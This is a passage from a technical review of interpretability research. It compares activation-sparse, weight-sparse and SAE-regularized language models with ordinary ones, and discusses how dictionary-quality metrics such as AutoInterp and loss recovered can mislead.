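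Korznikov and colleagues have already released the models needed for such a test. The release includes all 35 of their models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training. One is an ordinary model with the same prediction loss as the main sparse model. These two also have the same residual width, so an experimenter could train identically configured SAEs on their MLP outputs. However, all 35 models share one random seed, so measuring the variation between runs would require training new ones.

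An SAE on the MLP's output, or a transcoder, is trained only on the MLP's inputs and outputs. If two MLPs computed the same function on the same inputs, dictionaries trained on them would be the same, even if one MLP had eight active neurons and the other had hundreds. Sparse training can therefore improve these dictionaries only if it changes the function the MLP computes or the inputs it receives. An SAE on the hidden layer is trained on the activations themselves, so making them sparser can affect it directly.

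### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues built a similar pair of MLPs. They trained a dense MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no top-k rule, to imitate the same sparse layer of 8,192 neurons. The MLPs in the ordinary model with the same loss are also 1,024 neurons wide. After 50,000 training steps on the sparse layer's input-output pairs, the dense MLP had an NMSE of 0.078.

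They then measured how the sparse layer's neurons map onto the dense ones. For each sparse neuron, they averaged every dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which the sparse neuron was active, and scaled the averages to sum to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of each sparse neuron's total. In the reverse direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total.

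One dense neuron shows what this looks like. The four sparse neurons with the most influence on it have nothing obvious in common:

- one is active on "own" and promotes names of body parts
- one is active on "they" and promotes verbs
- one is active on "together" and promotes "again" and "in"
- one is active on "upon" and promotes expressions of time

The figure of 150 adds little to the figure of 20, because if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons connects to 20 dense ones, the 1,024 dense neurons must average $8{,}192\times20/1{,}024=160$ connections each. The experiment does show that each sparse neuron's connections are concentrated on about 2% of the dense layer, far more concentrated than in Korznikov and colleagues' random baseline.

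Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to map to the same dense neurons. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between two sparse neurons' distributions averaged about 0.29 for pairs that were active together much more often than chance, and 0.44 for pairs that tended to avoid each other. An average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighted by how much each neuron contributed to a given dense neuron, had a cosine of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when the neurons were shuffled.

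This comparison shows how much harder individual neurons are to interpret when a layer has fewer of them and no limit on how many are active. It doesn't show which change matters more, because both were made at once. Training a dense MLP with all 8,192 neurons would help separate the two effects. The dense MLP was also trained only to imitate a sparse layer, not to predict text, so an ordinary model might mix its features differently.

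The experiment is more encouraging about learning dictionaries from dense layers. The dense MLP's neurons are thoroughly polysemantic, but its outputs are close to the sparse layer's, so an SAE trained on those outputs should find a similar dictionary. The remaining error of 0.078 could still matter, since it is about eight times the transcoder's error on the sparse layer. Training a transcoder on the dense MLP and measuring how well it recovers the sparse neurons would test this. If its MMCS stayed near 0.7, polysemantic neurons would be much less of an obstacle to transcoders than to people reading the neurons one by one.

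### How comparisons between models mislead

Even a carefully matched experiment could give the wrong answer, because the usual measures of dictionary quality depend on unrelated properties of the language model.

An SAE with an L1 penalty is sensitive to the scale of the activations. With $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE reduces a feature of strength 1 to 0.9. If another model represents the same feature at a tenth of the strength, the SAE reduces it from 0.1 to 0. The same coefficient therefore gives a lower L0 and more error in the second model, even though the models differ only in scale. Models pretrained with an L1 penalty are especially likely to have small activations, because of the rescaling loophole. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's account of training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, describes normalizing the activations before training, which removes overall differences in scale. Bai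 and Ma mention no such step, and used the same coefficient for every size of model. SAEs with a top-k rule avoid most of this problem.

Normalization doesn't help if most of the variance lies along a few directions. For example, an ordinary model's MLP outputs might have a total variance of 100, with 90 along a single direction. An SAE that captures this direction perfectly and half the remaining variance has an NMSE of 0.05. A sparse model without the dominant direction would have a total variance of 10, and an SAE that captures half of it has an NMSE of 0.5. The second SAE seems ten times worse, even though both leave the same amount of variance unexplained. The sparse model could also look better than it should if sparse training created a dominant direction. Comparing how the variance is distributed in the two models would reveal the problem.

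Loss recovered depends on a baseline that changes from one model to another, as in Bai and Ma's results. In the second layer of their two-layer models, the SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.22 in GPT-2 and 0.25 in CRATE, yet loss recovered was higher for CRATE (95.7%) than for GPT-2 (92.2%). If these figures are right, zeroing the activations must have raised the loss by about 2.8 in GPT-2 and 5.8 in CRATE. That is plausible because GPT-2's residual stream carries information past the MLP, whereas zeroing the layer's activations in CRATE erases the token's whole vector. A penalty on an ordinary MLP changes the architecture much less, but it could still change how much the model relies on that layer.

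AutoInterp scores can fail in a more basic way, by not distinguishing trained models from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. The third used the models' weights from before training.

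For 100 entries from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the entry. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

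The control suggests that random models score so well because even random layers keep some of the structure of the text, as long as each token has a consistent embedding. An SAE can then find entries that respond to particular words. These entries are easy to describe, but they reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each entry's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. It generally stayed lower in random models, and their entries didn't become more complex in later layers.

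That makes it harder to say what would make a sparsely trained model's dictionary better. *TopK Language Models* treats a narrow spread over tokens as an advantage of its sparse models, because it makes each dimension more specific. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, a narrow spread was a sign that an entry might only be detecting a word. If a dictionary from a sparse model had higher AutoInterp scores than one from an ordinary model, an experimenter would therefore need to check that its entries weren't just responding to fewer distinct tokens. Scoring SAEs on randomized versions of both models would also show how much of each score requires no learning by the language model.

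## Is an activation penalty needed at all?

Penalizing activations is only one way to make a language model easier to decompose. The neurons of ordinary models may already be good enough for tracing how the model makes a prediction. If they aren't, a developer could make the weights sparse instead, or add a dictionary's error to the model's training loss.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons are needed to account for one kind of prediction in an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Its MLPs use SiLU, so it lacks the exact zeros that ReLU models develop even without a penalty.

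The task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers took 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and searched for the neurons responsible for the preference. They then froze all other neurons at their average activations and checked how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They did this for four sentence patterns.

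Earlier studies found much smaller circuits with SAEs than without them, but they compared SAE entries to the coordinates of the MLP's output. Those coordinates have no special status, because the output goes into the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used neurons instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those using output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

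A better method of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between a neuron's activations on the two sentences. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers for the sentence in question, and scores each neuron by

$$(\text{activation on this sentence}-\text{activation on its pair})\times\text{gradient of the preference}$$

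Gated MLPs need a correction because multiplying each value by its gradient counts the product of the gate and up values twice. If a neuron's gate value is 3 and its up value is 2, their product is 6, but this method gives 6 for the gate and 6 for the up value, which add up to 12. RelP halves both, so the total is 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control it. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. Circuits made of SAE entries were about the same size. Neurons also did nearly as well as SAEs in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

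### Few important neurons can have many meanings

A small circuit doesn't require sparse activations. Suppose 10,000 neurons are active. One hundred of them each raise the preference for "have" by 0.03, and the other 9,900 each raise or lower it by 0.001 at random. The 100 neurons contribute 3 in total, while the others mostly cancel and typically shift the preference by only about 0.1. One could therefore explain the preference with 1% of the neurons, even though all of them are active.

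A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons either. If a neuron responds to both plural nouns and chemistry, it still counts as one neuron in the agreement circuit, and its second meaning doesn't matter because the test sentences aren't about chemistry. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found contain neurons like this. For one sentence pattern, the fourth most influential neuron at the subject noun is described as responding to chemical production when its activation is positive, and to French words such as "pourrait" and "va" when it is negative.

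The researchers' best evidence that some neurons have a clear role comes from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to first identify Texas. For this question, the researchers used RelP to select 257 neurons, after excluding 12 that are active on almost every input. They then chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An Anthropic study had used transcoders to find the same groups in another model.

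Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

These experiments show that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the expected way. But the researchers selected these 23 neurons for their descriptions, and they are only 9% of the neurons RelP found. The other 234 may be harder to understand.

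Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. In 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons that matter almost exclusively when the sum ends in a particular digit. The description of one neuron, for sums ending in 7, is about years such as 2017 and 1797, which fits its role. But the description of another, for sums ending in 1, is about the word "and" before lists. A neuron with a simple role in arithmetic could therefore get a low AutoInterp score if its description comes from ordinary text.

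Someone who favours activation penalties can accept all of these results. Arora and colleagues must trace a new circuit for each kind of prediction, and they acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. By contrast, in a model with a top-k rule in its MLPs, the active neurons account for an MLP's entire output on every token.

A fairer comparison would use RelP on a sparse model and an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Korznikov and colleagues used a different search to find the small circuits in their sparse model, so those circuits aren't directly comparable. If the ordinary model's circuits were just as small, the argument for sparse training would depend on how clear the neurons' meanings are.

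### Specialized neurons without a penalty

Ordinary training can produce neurons with a single role, at least in simple networks. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data. Each input was a list of 60 numbers drawn from one of 25 clusters. Some of the numbers revealed the cluster, and the correct output depended on one of the others, a different one for each cluster. The network therefore had to identify each input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule, without being given cluster labels.

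They called a neuron specialized if its input weights lay almost entirely along the two directions relevant to one cluster. A random neuron would almost never pass this test. They then measured the share of each specialized neuron's squared activation that came from its own cluster. This share would be 4% if the neuron responded equally to all the clusters.

| Activation function | Neurons that matter | Specialized | Of these, more than half of activation from own cluster | Share that pass both tests |
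|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | about 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | about 36% |
| Gated, with ReLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | about 42% |
| Gated, with SiLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | about 41% |

(The "neurons that matter" are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance. The last column is the product of the two before it.)

Between 10% and 42% of the important neurons therefore specialized, activating mostly on a single cluster, without any pressure to do so. Neurons also specialized when the clusters' directions overlapped.

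Language models differ from this setting in ways that make specialized neurons less likely. Here, each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a token can have many features at once. The layer has about 164 neurons per cluster, and the 60 input dimensions have room for all 50 relevant directions, so superposition is unnecessary. Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained with squared error, which doesn't favour polysemantic neurons the way the language-modelling loss can.

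The results also give some support for using ReLU. On average, a specialized neuron got 65% of its squared activation from its own cluster with ReLU and 44% with GELU. In the gated networks, the figures were 95% with ReLU and 67% with SiLU. A function that can turn neurons off completely may therefore help them respond to one thing, although the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty would help further.

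### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

An activation penalty limits how many neurons are active, but not how many other neurons each one affects. In Korznikov and colleagues' story model, an active neuron can add to all 256 residual dimensions, and every neuron in later layers can take input from all of them. Tracing the effect of even eight neurons can therefore involve thousands of weak connections.

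In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

In such a model, one neuron can directly affect another only if it adds to a residual dimension that the other takes input from. If each neuron used 8 of 2,048 dimensions at random, this would be true of about 3% of pairs, compared with practically all pairs in an ordinary model.

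The researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each required choosing between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections (nonzero weights). Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

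The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which quote comes next. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including those nine, so one might be able to find the circuit without already knowing the task.

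Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To close a nested list, the model estimates how many brackets are open by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models tested.

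The small circuits may not show what the models really compute. Jacob Drori replicated the main results, but he also presents evidence for this concern in the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. One general weakness is freezing neurons outside the circuit at their averages. If a neuron is usually 0 but sometimes 10, its average might be 0.1, and freezing it there removes the occasional large value, which the real model has to handle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which neurons outside the circuit take values from other texts instead of their averages.

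### Weight-sparse models also limit activations

Gao and colleagues did use activation sparsity. At each point in the network where they looked for circuits, including the MLP neurons, they kept the quarter of values with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. This limit is much weaker than the one in the main story model, which allows 8 neurons out of 8,192.

They also varied this limit. Making activations sparser improved the tradeoff between prediction loss and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it. With sparse weights, more activations could be nonzero before features became polysemantic. For tracing circuits, limiting the weights seems to reduce the need for activation sparsity but not remove it.

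The strongest reason to penalize activations rather than weights is that it takes far less compute. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because GPUs handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The L1 penalty of Cetin and colleagues raised prediction loss by about 2% and made the model faster. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside of his approach, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

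Gao and colleagues don't report training an SAE on a weight-sparse model, so their results concern the model's own units and connections, not a dictionary trained on its activations. They did try using a weight-sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the ordinary model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's and back. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose dictionary entries are the sparse model's residual dimensions.

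A person can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its dimensions, and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. Changing a dimension for quote type made the ordinary model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second change, involving the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, suggest that a sparse model could help interpret an ordinary model without replacing it.

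### Adding a dictionary's error to the training loss

If the aim is a better dictionary, the most direct approach is to train the language model to have one. Peter Lai did this in the LessWrong experiment on SAE regularization. The model was a version of GPT-2 with four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Five SAEs trained alongside it, one on the embeddings and one after each layer. The training loss was

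$$\text{prediction loss}+\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\left(\lambda_i\,\frac{\text{reconstruction error}_i}{\|x_i\|}+\text{sparsity penalty}_i\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $x_i$ is the activation vector that SAE number $i$ reconstructs.

Dividing by the length of $x_i$ is meant to stop the model from lowering the reconstruction error simply by shrinking its activations. The sparsity penalty has no such correction, so the model could still lower an ordinary L1 penalty on coefficients by shrinking its activations, and GPT-2's layer normalization would undo the change in scale.

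The model and its SAEs could adapt to each other, making the SAEs look good without making the model easier to interpret. Lai therefore discarded the original SAEs and trained new ones, with different settings, on ten pairs of models. At an L0 of about 50, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction generally harmed predictions less in the regularized models. The gain was least reliable at the third layer, where regularization sometimes made the SAEs worse.

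The benefit therefore doesn't depend on keeping the particular SAEs that shaped the model. But an L0 of 50 is not very sparse for a vector with only 64 coordinates. The model could also have adapted to SAEs in general. For example, it could use a single direction to represent two features that often occur together, which would make the reconstruction sparser but the SAE's entry polysemantic. Lai saw no sign of this when working with the features but didn't measure their interpretability.

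The experiment also can't show how the method would affect a larger model's prediction loss. The regularized models had a slightly lower loss, probably because the small Shakespeare dataset makes overfitting easy and the extra terms discouraged it. A model trained on much more text would overfit less, so the terms would help it less and might raise its loss.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method for deliberately fitting a trained model to one trained SAE. The method makes small changes to the model's weights so that its predictions with the SAE inserted are closer to the original model's. This improved predictions at a given sparsity, along with several other measures of SAE quality. But since the SAE stays the same, some of the improvement may come from the model compensating for the SAE's errors.

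A plain L1 penalty doesn't involve a learned dictionary, so the model can't adapt to one. It does favour a particular fixed dictionary, though. Suppose that an SAE for a ReLU layer has exactly one entry per neuron, and that each entry copies its neuron. Its coefficients are then the activations $h$ themselves, and its reconstruction is perfect, so its loss is

$$\|h-h\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1=\lambda\|h\|_1$$

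This is the L1 penalty. Penalizing activations is therefore the same as SAE regularization with the dictionary fixed to the neurons.

SAE regularization lets the dictionary move towards whatever directions are useful for the model's predictions, but the model and dictionary may adapt to each other in ways that leave those directions hard for people to interpret. An L1 penalty avoids this risk but pushes features towards single neurons, even if there are more features than neurons. One could compare the methods by training models with each to the same prediction loss, then training several types of SAE on every model. If dictionary quality improved only for the type of SAE used during training, that would suggest the model had adapted to that type.

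### Comparing the approaches

SAE regularization is the only approach in the table for which researchers have compared dictionaries later learned from models trained with and without the constraint, and they did so only in tiny models.

| Approach | What is constrained | Cost | Largest model tested | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty or top-k rule | Activations | Loss about 1–2% higher in most L1 tests, and about 10% higher with a top-k rule on the residual stream | 5.79 billion parameters for speed, about 1 billion for interpretability | AutoInterp scores, steering and small circuits |
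| Ordinary neurons, traced with RelP | Nothing | No extra training, but a new circuit for each kind of prediction | 9 billion parameters | Circuits about as small as those of SAEs, and steering |
| Sparse weights | Weights, and activations mildly | 100–1,000 times as much compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller at equal loss, some checked by hand |
| SAE regularization | Residual stream, through the SAEs' losses | Five SAEs to train with the model; effect on the loss of larger models unknown | Four layers, 64 residual dimensions | Less damage to predictions from SAEs trained afterwards |
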